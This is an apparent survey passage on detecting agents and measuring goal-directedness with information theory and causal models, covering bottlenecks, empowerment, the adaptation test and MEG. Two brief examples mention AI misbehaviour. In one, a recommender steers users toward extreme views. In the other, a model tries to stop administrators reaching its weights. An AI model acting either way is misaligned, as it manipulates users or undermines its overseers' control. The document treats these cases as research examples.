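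Quadratic extrapolation, a resampling method, calculates the information from the full log and from smaller parts of it, then fits a curve to predict the value for unlimited data. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* compared this with subtracting an estimate from shuffled data, for two variables with R states each that jointly carry information about a third with S states. Both methods worked well once the number of samples exceeded 4 × S × R × R. That threshold is 32 samples for the landing light and its two switches, and 8,192 for two groups of five on/off variables and one on/off target. Extrapolation still tended to overestimate the joint information and the synergy slightly, while shuffling tended to underestimate them slightly, so using both gives a rough range for the true value.

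An analyst can also repeat the entire boundary search on randomly chosen stretches of the log and count how often each variable ends up inside the agent. If a variable keeps changing sides, its assignment is unreliable. A stable boundary can still be wrong, because every stretch has the same kind of bias, and a search that tends to split off a single variable may do so every time.

Simulations with known agents can catch errors of this kind. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* tested bias corrections on simulated neurons because the true information in real recordings is unknown. It found that the upward bias was worst for neurons that were rarely active, which is a further reason to distrust results about rarely used switches. Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia similarly tested measures from integrated information theory on a minimal simulated agent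 and its environment. A useful simulation has the same number of rows and the same time step as the real log, and includes the difficult cases: two devices that interact, two that behave identically, a switch that rarely moves and a column of unrelated coin tosses. At least one simulation should contain no agent, to check whether the method falsely detects one.

None of these checks can distinguish two systems that produce identical recordings, such as the pair of devices that copy each other and the pair that invert their own states, but interventions can. Zarncke notes that interventions would reveal the causal structure but left them out of the project. They can also show whether a system adapts. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly but wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. Even a small intervention can correct a border. If somebody shades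 one of the solar panels for an hour, only that panel's internal states will change, which will show that the single agent in the log is really two devices.

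## Information bottlenecks and agency

Most of the methods described so far look for a border that little information crosses. Whether such a bottleneck is evidence of an agent depends partly on what "bottleneck" means. It can mean a narrow channel, such as the two noisy arrows that connect the thermostat to its surroundings, or a compressed internal variable, such as a memory that keeps only what matters from past observations. A system can have one without the other. A telegraph wire is a narrow channel that stores nothing, while a bird takes in a lot of information through its eyes and may remember only where it hid its food.

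### A memory that keeps what matters

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, gave the second sense a formula. Let X be a set of past observations, Y the target they should help to predict, and X̃ the memory. The best memory is the one that minimises

I(X̃;X) − β I(X̃;Y).

The objective penalizes the first term, the number of bits the memory retains about the observations, and rewards the second, the number of bits it retains about the target. The constant β sets how many bits of storage one bit about the target is worth. The best memory retains nothing when β is zero, and finer detail becomes worth keeping as β grows.

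Suppose the weather stays the same for a month and the thermostat takes three readings, each with an independent one-in-five chance of being wrong. The target is the weather. The memory could store all three readings in order, the number of "cold" readings, only the majority reading, or nothing.

| Stored | Bits about readings | Bits about weather | Score, β = 1 | Score, β = 5 | Score, β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
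| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority | 1.000 | 0.518 | 0.48 | −1.59 | −9.37 |
| Number of "cold" readings | 1.999 | 0.594 | 1.41 | −0.97 | −9.88 |
| All three in order | 2.760 | 0.594 | 2.17 | −0.21 | −9.12 |

Lower scores are better. Of these four options, storing nothing scores best until β reaches about 1.9, storing the majority scores best from there to about 13, and storing the number of "cold" readings scores best after that. The order of the readings is never worth storing, because it adds no information about the weather once the number of "cold" readings is known. Tishby and colleagues also allow memories that make random errors, and a small error rate would slightly improve the majority's score at any of these values of β.

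The formula needs a target, which determines what the memory should keep. In Tishby and colleagues' example of recorded speech, the target could be the words or the speaker's identity. The choice also matters for an agent's memory. If the thermostat's sensor also registered a street lamp that switches on and off on a regular schedule, a memory designed to predict the next observation would keep track of the lamp, while one designed to choose when to heat the room would discard it. The method can show how efficiently a memory serves a given target, but it can't identify which target, if any, the system has.

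Compression also occurs in things that have no target. *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) connects the information bottleneck method to computational mechanics, which groups together histories that lead to the same predictions, much as a causal blanket does. A lake's temperature, for example, summarizes weeks of sunshine and wind in one number that helps predict tomorrow's water temperature, but this does not make the lake an agent.

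### How much reaches the actuator

A thermostat's internal processing can't add information about the weather that its sensor failed to pick up. This follows from the data-processing inequality, which *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) uses to show that a compressed variable can't hold more information about the target than the original did. Consistent with this limit, the sensor holds 0.278 bits about the weather, the memory 0.266 and the actuator 0.255.

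The chain rule for mutual information shows where the missing bits go. The sensor and the memory together share a fixed amount with the weather, and it can be split in two ways:

I(W;S) + I(W;M|S) = I(W;M) + I(W;S|M).

The memory depends on the weather only through the sensor, so I(W;M|S) is zero. The memory therefore carries I(W;S|M) = 0.012 bits less information about the weather than the sensor does, because of copying errors.

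The ceiling depends on the sensor being the only route from the weather to the actuator. If cold air also made the actuator stick, the actuator could share more information with the weather than the sensor does. Repeated readings also raise the ceiling. In the table, the majority of the three readings shares 0.518 bits with the weather, which is more than the 0.278 bits from a single reading but less than the 0.594 bits from all three together.

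### What feedback can achieve

The same limit applies to what a device can do with its information. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare a controller that acts without looking (open loop) with one whose action depends on a reading (closed loop). Let X be the state of the controlled system before the action, X′ its state afterwards and C the state of the controller. Their bound is

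H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

where ΔH_open is the largest fall in entropy that any single action could produce without looking, whatever the starting distribution. Each bit that the controller gathers can therefore reduce the system's entropy by at most one further bit. A longer treatment by the same pair, Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, proves this in four steps:

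1. Once the controller is in state c, it applies one fixed action to a system with distribution P(x|c). That is open-loop control of a different starting distribution, so H(X′|c) ≥ H(X|c) − ΔH_open.
2. Averaging over the controller's states gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open.
3. An observer who can't see the controller is at least as uncertain about the result, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C).
4. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the bound, because H(X) − H(X|C) is I(X;C).

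One of their examples matches the thermostat's sensor when the error rate is set to 0.2. A controller reads a fair bit, flips it if the reading is 1 and leaves it alone if the reading is 0. The bit ends up as 0 whenever the reading was right, which is 80% of the time, so its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.722, a drop of 0.278 bits. Flipping or leaving the bit blindly can't reduce its entropy, and the reading carries 0.278 bits of information about the bit's initial value, so the drop exactly equals the information the sensor supplied.

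Controllers often fall short of the bound. Suppose the bit is 1 only 10% of the time, so its entropy starts at 0.469 bits. The sensor now supplies 0.105 bits of information, but the same rule leaves the bit at 1 in 20% of cases and raises its entropy to 0.722 bits. Most readings of 1 are now false alarms, so the controller would do better to leave the bit unchanged.

How much a controller lowers entropy depends on how it uses a reading as well as on the information the reading contains. Suppose a temperature varies around its target with a variance of 1, and the sensor adds independent noise with the same variance, both normally distributed. Each reading supplies half a bit of information about the temperature. If the controller subtracts the whole reading from the temperature, only the sensor noise remains, which also has a variance of 1, so the entropy doesn't fall. Subtracting half the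 reading leaves a variance of 0.5 and lowers the entropy by the full half bit.

The bound limits how well a device behind a narrow cut can regulate anything by feedback. Touchette and Lloyd show that a controller of a chaotic system, whose uncertainty grows with every step, has to gather at least as many bits per step as the system gains. If disturbances add 0.5 bits of uncertainty a minute, a device whose sensor supplies 0.278 bits a minute will fall behind. This counts against treating a small amount of information crossing the border as a sign of agency, because a search for the border with the least crossing information favours systems that can do little by feedback. If no information crosses the border, the system inside can't use feedback on its surroundings at all.

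Good regulation doesn't prove that a system uses much information either. An actuator that always sets the bit to 0 removes a whole bit of entropy without reading anything, and a thermos flask keeps soup warm without a sensor. Entropy also doesn't measure which state the controller brings about. If the controller in the fair-bit example flipped zeros instead of ones, the bit would end up as 1 in 80% of cases and its entropy would fall by the same 0.278 bits. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to more general cost functions, which can distinguish the two controllers but have to be specified by someone.

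### Systems that predict themselves

Krakauer and colleagues ask how much of a system's future comes from the system itself. An early version of Krakauer and colleagues' theory defines three quantities for a group G and its environment E, with a prime again marking the next state:

A\* = I(G′;G)

A = I(G′;G|E)

nC = I(G′;E|G).

A\* is the group's autonomy, the number of bits its present state provides about its next one. A is a second kind of autonomy that counts only what the environment doesn't already predict. The last quantity, non-closure, is Critch's infiltration extended to the whole group, so it also counts what enters through the passive boundary.

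Autonomy, unlike the value of an undirected cut, can differ between the two sides of a border, so it can distinguish inside from outside. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* (2023) therefore counts 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment, which makes 30 for the thermostat instead of 15. With one-minute steps and new weather every minute, the device has an autonomy of 1.838 bits. The weather and the room together have none, because the next weather is random and the next room temperature depends on the actuator.

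However, it doesn't identify the thermostat's boundary. Krakauer and colleagues propose adding variables to a group one at a time and keeping each one that raises autonomy. They treat a fall in non-closure as further evidence that the variable belongs.

| Group | Autonomy (A\*) | Non-closure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor, memory, actuator | 1.838 bits | 0.278 bits |
| The same and the weather | 2.116 bits | 0 |
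| All five variables | 2.395 bits | 0 |

Adding the weather improves both values, and adding the room raises autonomy again, so the procedure absorbs the whole environment. As Krakauer and colleagues note, enlarging a group can never reduce its autonomy. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* uses a criterion under which adding another species must make prediction worse. That criterion therefore needs a measure that corrects for group size.

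A system that does nothing can also have high autonomy. If three switches have rusted in place, each equally likely to be stuck on or off, their current state perfectly predicts their future state. They have 3 bits of autonomy and zero non-closure, both better than the thermostat's values.

To exclude trivial cases like this, Krakauer and colleagues subtract A from A\*. The difference, non-trivial closure, is large when a system contains information about its environment and can therefore predict the environment's influence. The rusted switches score zero. But a weather sensor with nothing attached to it, which isn't an agent, scores 0.096 bits when the weather lasts a month, because each reading helps to predict the next one and the weather accounts for the whole connection between them.

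A\* − A can also be negative. Suppose a lamp changes state whenever a fair coin in its environment lands heads. The lamp's present state alone provides 0 bits about its next state, but 1 bit when the coin's result is also known, so A\* is 0 and A is 1. The published version of the theory, by Krakauer and colleagues, uses A\* for organisms, which share information with their surroundings and store more information of their own. It uses A for colonies, where regulation depends on system and environment jointly. The earlier version linked communities to a high value of A\* − A, although synergy like the lamp's lowers that value.

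Krakauer and colleagues add that individuals seem to need mechanisms that monitor their internal state and correct deviations. Their formulas don't test for these mechanisms, because a time series can be predictable without them.

### Scrambling what a system knows

We can test whether information helps a system persist by destroying the information and seeing what happens. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, start with a system, an environment, a joint distribution over their initial states and a period of time. They measure the system's viability at the end of the period by its negative entropy, reasoning that a living thing can survive only in a small set of states. They define the value of the information as the difference in viability between the actual outcome and the outcome after an intervention that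 scrambles the correlations between system and environment.

The examples include a rock, a hurricane and a bird. Swapping rocks between fields makes little difference to how many have crumbled a year later. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air will be in much the same state after an hour. A bird that has hidden its food for the winter is more likely to die if somebody moves it to an unfamiliar forest, because its memory of the hiding places no longer matches the world.

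A small calculation shows how the measure separates useful information from the rest. Suppose the bird has hidden its food in one of two trees and can check only one of them. It also remembers which of two paths a fox took in autumn, which has no effect on its survival. Its memory and the forest share 2 bits. Treat a living bird in spring as a single state and a dead one as eight equally likely stages of decay. With its memory intact, the bird always survives and the final entropy is 0. If the memory of the tree is scrambled, half the birds die and the final entropy is

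h(0.5) + 0.5 × log₂ 8 = 2.5 bits.

The value of the information is thus 2.5 bits of viability. Scrambling only the memory of the fox does not reduce viability, so the least information that preserves full viability is the 1 bit about the tree. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this minimum the semantic information. They call its share of the total information, here 50%, the semantic efficiency. The value of information can also be negative, as it would be for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

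This measure handles the rock better than autonomy does, but it excludes some systems that a search for agents should include. Moving a thermostat to a house with different weather doesn't shorten its life, so its readings have no semantic information. A chess program stays on the disk whether or not it has information about the board position. Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow other viability functions, so one could instead score whether the room is warm or the game is won. But they chose self-maintenance to avoid goals that an outside scientist assigns to a system.

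This approach also takes the border between system and environment as an input, and its result depends on that border, the period and the initial distribution. Kolchinsky and Wolpert discuss choosing all three to maximise semantic information, which could in principle identify agents automatically. For information that a system gathers during the period, they replace the initial correlation with transfer entropy, which does not detect the influence between two devices that copy each other perfectly.

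### Empowerment and plasticity

Empowerment measures what a system could do to its surroundings and then notice. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, defines it as the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to its own later sensor readings:

empowerment = max I(action; later reading),

where the maximum runs over all probability distributions for the actions. If the thermostat's sensor measures the room, an action has to pass through two arrows that each fail one time in five. The reading then disagrees with the action 32% of the time, and the empowerment is 1 − h(0.32) = 0.096 bits. With the outdoor sensor of the original chain, it is 0, because nothing the device does ever reaches its sensor. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives a similar case, a robot that can push a box but can't sense where the box is.

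Because empowerment is defined as a maximum, it measures an agent's potential influence. A guard who never presses an alarm button has the same empowerment as one who presses it every night, provided both would hear the alarm. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) likewise uses the maximising actions to score a situation, without implying that anyone will take them. The paper gives an upper limit on empowerment of T log₂ |𝒜| bits for T steps with |𝒜| possible actions at each step, so ten on/off choices can provide at most 10 bits.

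An agent should also respond to what it observes. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) traces how Capdepuy redefined empowerment as directed information from actions to observations, which allows for feedback between them. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines plasticity as the directed information from observations to actions. A machine that always does the same thing, or follows a fixed sequence whatever it observes, has no plasticity. Since one side's actions are the other side's observations, the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment and vice versa.

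Abel and colleagues prove that there is a trade-off between plasticity, the directed information from observations to actions, and empowerment, the directed information from actions to observations. Over the same stretch of time, their sum can't exceed the most information the observations could carry or the most the actions could carry, whichever is smaller. This is because the two add up to the mutual information between actions and observations, which can't exceed the capacity of either sequence. Their example is a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the first room the light comes on and goes off at random, so the mouse can learn from it but can't control it. In the last room the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new from the light. An agent can still alternate between periods of high plasticity and high empowerment.

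They speculate that an input–output system is an agent if and only if both quantities are above zero. A relay is a good test case. Suppose that at every step the relay sends out the last bit it received, and the line echoes each bit back with an error one time in five. The table gives the bits per step for relays with different copying error rates.

| Relay's error rate | Plasticity | Empowerment |
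|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.722 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.653 | 0.012 |
| 10% | 0.358 | 0.105 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.278 |

The perfect relay has no empowerment, because its output is fully predictable from the past echoes. With a 1% error rate, its empowerment and plasticity are both above zero, so it would count as an agent, even though its empowerment comes entirely from its errors. At a 50% error rate, it sends random bits regardless of its input, so its empowerment is at its highest and its plasticity is zero.

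These figures describe one relay on one line. Abel and colleagues also let empowerment range over everything that could replace the relay, and plasticity over many possible environments. Even the error-free relay then has 0.278 bits of empowerment and up to 1 bit of plasticity per step, so it passes the test. Requiring both quantities is a sensible minimum because it rules out rocks and clocks, but it isn't enough, since it still admits the relay.

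### How narrow should the boundary be?

*Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets*, an online post, points out that a rock is not an agent, even though it has a clear boundary that usually outlasts a living thing's. The post suggests that an agent's exchange of information with the world should fall between a lower limit that excludes rocks and an upper limit that excludes pure noise. One reader disputed the comparison because a hammer blow destroys a rock's boundary, while an injured person may recover and keep theirs. This is a fair point about resilience, but it has little to do with how much information crosses the boundary.

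An upper limit would cause problems with animals. Imagine an animal with 1,000 sensory receptors, each sharing 0.278 bits with a different feature of its surroundings. Its senses take in 278 bits at a time, a thousand times as much as the thermostat's sensor, but it reduces all this to a single signal of at most 1 bit, telling its muscles to flee or stay. A minimum cut with a muscle seeded inside and the surroundings seeded outside would pass behind the senses, where the least information crosses, and assign the animal's eyes to the environment. Another reader of the post notes that human brains contain many tight bottlenecks of this kind. The two senses of "bottleneck" therefore conflict, because the better an agent compresses what it perceives, the more likely a minimum cut is to fall inside the agent.

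No pair of limits could distinguish the thermostat from a signal repeater on a long cable. The repeater has an incoming signal, a receiver, a buffer, a transmitter and a signal at the far end. If the cable corrupts one bit in five on each side and the internal copies fail one time in a hundred, the repeater has the same causal graph and joint distribution as the thermostat chain. Any information measure calculated from these five variables alone, including the value of each cut, autonomy and empowerment, must therefore be the same for both. Telling them apart would require a fact from outside the graph, such as whether somebody would rewire the thermostat if switching on the heating began to cool the room.

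## Testing whether the enclosed part pursues a goal

To test whether a device pursues a goal, an experimenter can change what its outputs do and see whether it responds, or disturb its surroundings and see whether they return to the same state. An observer who can't intervene can check whether assuming a goal helps predict what the device does. These tests give different answers for thermostats, and researchers disagree about whether any of them measures a property of the device itself.

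### Changing what the actions do

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. With probability p = 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips on ice to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The causal graph is D → X → U, where D is the mouse's choice, X is its position and U records whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.70.

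| p | q | Chance of cheese, going right | Chance of cheese, going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

An ordinary causal graph has no node for the slipperiness of the ice or the usual place of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues therefore give every variable a mechanism variable, which sets how that variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism variable for X is p, the one for U is q, and the one for D is the mouse's decision rule. If an experimenter changes q from 0.9 to 0.1 and runs enough trials for the mouse to notice, the mouse starts going left, so the graph gets an arrow from q to the decision rule. The graph also gets an arrow from p to the decision rule, for the same reason. Moving the mouse by hand in a single trial would change X without changing its mechanism, and would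 give the mouse nothing to adapt to.

The mouse values the cheese for its own sake, but the ice matters to it only because of the cheese. To capture this difference, the method labels some of the arrows between mechanisms as terminal. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's after the experimenter has stopped W from affecting any other variable; and
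- V's mechanism no longer responds once V has no effect on anything.

The arrow from q to the decision rule is terminal. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the graph, so it has no outgoing effects to disconnect. A mouse whose choices didn't affect its position would have no reason to react to where the cheese is. The arrow from p isn't terminal, because a mouse with the same chance of cheese in every square would ignore the ice.

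The discovery procedure has four steps:

1. Find all the arrows by the usual interventions, applied to mechanisms as well as ordinary variables.
2. Test whether each arrow between mechanisms is terminal.
3. For each terminal arrow, mark the variable whose mechanism it enters as a decision, and the variable whose mechanism it leaves as a utility, meaning something the agent values.
4. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if a chain of terminal arrows connects their mechanisms.

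For the mouse, this correctly makes D a decision and U a utility, while X is neither. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the decisions, the utilities and the agent to which each belongs, under five assumptions:

- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each.
- Every agent chooses the best policy in every situation, whatever the experimenter has done to the mechanisms.
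- An agent with several equally good policies always picks among them in the same order.
- Only decisions have terminal arrows leading into their mechanisms.
- The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic rule based on its direct causes.

The assumption about terminal arrows nearly restates the definition of an agent. The theorem therefore shows that the procedure finds whatever fits the definition, but not whether the definition is good.

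The assumption about connected groups fails in some familiar situations. If a person and a robot assistant share the same utility, the procedure merges them into one agent. It also misses an agent whose choices affect its own utility only by changing another agent's policy.

The procedure also doesn't draw a border between agent and environment. The graph leaves out the mouse's brain, and the procedure gives the cheese the same agent label as the mouse's choice. But once partitioning has produced a candidate agent, the procedure can test whether any variable on the candidate's active boundary is a decision.

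### Thermostats and their makers

If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, an installed thermostat would still switch it on in cold weather. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat isn't an agent by itself, but that the thermostat together with its design process is, because designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. By the same reasoning, a signal repeater isn't an agent by itself but forms one with its engineers, who would correct for a cable that inverted every bit.

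The same question applies to trained AI systems. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent because reinforcement learning would produce a different policy in a different environment. The finished policy generally isn't an agent, because it no longer changes. A deployed language model is harder to classify because its weights are fixed, but it may choose a different command if a user's prompt says that a command's effect has changed.

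The test can also reveal influence that designers have overlooked. A content recommender might earn more clicks by pushing its users towards extreme views, which make their clicks easier to predict. One proposed remedy rewards the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it gains nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually train such predictors on past users, whose clicks already reflect how people respond to recommendations. If people responded differently, the predictions would change, and so would the recommender's policy. On this interpretation, the recommender still influences its users' opinions in a goal-directed way.

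### Objections to the adaptation test

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that the method doesn't define which variables are mechanisms. A modeller can describe the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the method finds an agent only in the description that includes them. Kenton and colleagues distinguish mechanisms from other variables by using repeated trials, in which a mechanism is whatever stays fixed from one trial to the next. This works well in a laboratory or a training run, but for an animal in the wild, the modeller has to decide how long a change must last before it counts as a change of mechanism.

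The theorem also assumes that every agent has fully adapted before anyone measures its decision rule, which strictly takes infinitely many trials. A mouse that needs 200 trials to learn would look like a rock in an experiment with 50. The change must also be large enough to alter the best choice. If q falls from 0.9 to 0.6 on the original ice, going right still gives the better chance of cheese (0.55), so even a perfectly rational mouse wouldn't react.

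Another obstacle is the number of experiments. Observing each of n two-valued variables under every setting of the others takes n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ experiments, each with many trials. That would mean 192 experiments for the mouse's three variables and their mechanisms, 5,120 for the thermostat chain, and about 10.5 million for a graph of ten variables and their mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues note that faster procedures exist but usually require further assumptions.

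### Returning to a target

Flint's description of optimising systems suggests a simpler experiment, in which we disturb a system in various ways and see whether it returns to the same small set of states. A room passes this test if the thermostat that heats it also measures its temperature. Suppose somebody leaves a window open until the temperature drops from 20°C to 12°C. Once the window is closed, the room warms to 20°C again, as it would from 5°C or 15°C.

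A cup of tea also passes this test, though nobody would say it is pursuing room temperature. If the room is at 20°C and the temperature difference between the tea and the room halves every 20 minutes, hot tea at 80°C and iced tea at 5°C will both be within a degree of 20°C after two hours.

Flint proposed a further property, redirectability. The thermostat seems to have it, since turning its dial to 18°C gives the room a new target temperature. But Kenton and colleagues reply that intervening on almost any variable changes where a system ends up. Cooling the room to 18°C redirects the tea in the same way, by changing the temperature at which it settles. The experiment also doesn't show which part of the system is the agent.

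### Predicting behaviour from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. A device description maps what the system observes directly to what it does. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually acts to achieve it. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand, then

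P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Orseau and colleagues tested this with a triangle that moves around a walled grid containing four balloons. A device description gives the triangle's next move for each combination of its last move and the object in front of it, which allows 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, fixed rules. An agent description gives the triangle one of only four goals, each a different balloon. Both kinds of description allow for mistakes. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better prediction.

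| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Changing balloons, if agents can switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Changing balloons, if agents can't switch goals | 64.49 | 92.14 |
| Moving at random | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The direct route to a balloon is about 940 times as probable under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions. The verdict on the route that changes course depends heavily on the model of an agent, and it reverses if agents can't switch goals. The calculation allows only agents and devices, so it classifies the random walk as a device with a probability of 92%, although neither kind of description predicts it well.

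Orseau and colleagues consider a thermostat a borderline case, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. They find a goal much more useful for describing the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play at a high level without searching ahead, and the goal of winning is far shorter to state than the network's weights. The adaptation test would reject the same network once training had ended, because the frozen network would keep playing for more territory even if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won.

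Kenton and colleagues object to the comparison because when a system makes only one yes/no choice, its behaviour is already so simple that naming a goal can't shorten the description. They add that it considers only what a system actually does, so a chance fit, such as the rock that blocks a pipe, can look like the pursuit of a goal. Orseau and colleagues also assume that someone has already identified the system and its inputs and outputs.

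### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the choice between agent and device with a score. Their maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, measures how much better a goal predicts a system's decisions than random guessing does. For a policy π and a utility function U,

MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( log π_β(D | causes of D) − log(1/|D|) ) ],

where the maximum runs over β, the sum runs over the decisions D, |D| is the number of options, and E averages over what the system actually does. The model policy π_β favours options with a higher expected utility, and does so more strongly as β increases. Among all policies that achieve the same average utility, it is the most random, so it assumes as little as possible beyond the goal and the system's level of success.

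Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For a single decision, the model chooses each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of β times its expected utility. The best fit is β = ln 2, which gives the option with the cheese a weight of 2 and the other a weight of ½, and therefore a probability of 2/2.5 = 0.8. The score is

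0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19,

or 0.278 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, or 1 bit. One that always avoids it scores the same, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result, since consistently missing the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than consistently getting it.

For the original thermostat chain, the score depends heavily on the proposed goal. With the actuator as the decision, the score is 1 − h(0.01) = 0.919 bits, close to the maximum of 1, if the goal is a room that is warm exactly when the weather is cold. The score is 0 if the goal is a warm room whatever the weather, because the actuator is on only half the time. The repeater's transmitter gets the same two scores for the corresponding goals. By this measure, a thermostat that the adaptation test rejects can be almost perfectly goal-directed.

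MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility doesn't change the score, and that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. They also extend the measure to unknown goals by searching for the utility function that best predicts the behaviour. They test both versions on a simulated agent that crosses a four-by-ten grid beside a cliff, with wind that sometimes pushes it towards the edge.

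In one experiment, the agent followed the best policy but sometimes acted at random. When it acted at random 10% of the time, it scored 2.4 for the reward it had been built to pursue and 26.1 for the best utility function a neural network could find. At 50%, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9. A low score for a stated goal is therefore weak evidence that a system isn't pursuing it.

In another experiment, the agent always followed the best policy, and the researchers made the task easier by enlarging the goal region.

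| Squares in the goal region | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues report that the score for the actual reward falls as the task gets easier, because success is then weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. In their figures, the score falls up to three goal squares but rises slightly at four. The score for the best utility found stays high because the agent keeps heading for the nearest goal squares, which is in effect a narrower goal. With one square, this score is below the score for the actual reward, presumably because the search guarantees only a lower bound.

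Measuring MEG requires an environment in which researchers can run different policies, so a log of behaviour isn't enough. MEG also describes behaviour only in the situations that occur, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move leads them to spend their time in different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest also measuring MEG after interventions, to separate lasting goals from those that only happen to fit the observed behaviour.

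### Language models

A language model's text alone reveals little about its goals. MacDermott and colleagues point out that, if the search allows enough utility functions, any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for the goal of producing exactly the actions it produces. An informative test therefore needs a specified outcome beyond the text. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives the example of a model running on a server and trying to prevent administrators from reaching its weights.

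A model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that tries to separate these explanations. It measures the model's abilities in controlled settings, calculates the best behaviour those abilities allow, and compares this with what the model does on the task. Suppose a task has three independent steps and a model completes each 90% of the time when tested separately. It should complete the whole task about 73% of the time. If it completes it only 40% of the time, the method attributes the gap to a lack of goal-directedness. That conclusion holds only if combining the steps takes no extra ability, such as keeping track of a long task.

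Other researchers look inside the model. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Xu and Rivera train classifiers to recognise from a network's internal activity whether it was trained with a sparse or a dense loss function, and treat sparsity as a sign of goal-directedness. This method doesn't need a list of possible goals, but its results depend on the assumption that sparsity indicates goal-directedness.

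### Is the goal in the system or in the description?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their examples is a mouse in a grid without cheese. Every way of moving is then equally good for getting cheese, so they argue that random wandering can't be distinguished from pursuing cheese. This isn't a serious problem for MEG, which gives every such mouse a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in that grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. But a score of zero means the goal doesn't help predict the behaviour, which is the right result.

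Their example of two mice is more damaging because, if each mouse bases its move on what the other does, the causal graph contains a loop and the usual calculation no longer works. Game theory can handle the loop, but it requires assumptions about what the mice know and whether they cooperate, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Kenton and colleagues allow loops between decision rules, but their theorem then requires each mouse to respond perfectly to the other.

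Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how precisely a goal can be specified. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Experiments can rule out some possibilities, such as by swapping the cheese for bread, but there will always be finer distinctions to test. MacDermott and colleagues prove a related result. If a system can affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate state, it must be at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. They see this as an advantage, because researchers can find evidence of long-term goals without waiting for the outcomes. The result also means that a high goal-directedness score can't show whether the system values the intermediate state or the distant outcome for its own sake.

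Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the argument from goals to agency as a whole. They adopt a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to achieve that goal. They argue that judging whether a system has any of these properties requires a prior choice, and they call the set of choices a reference frame.

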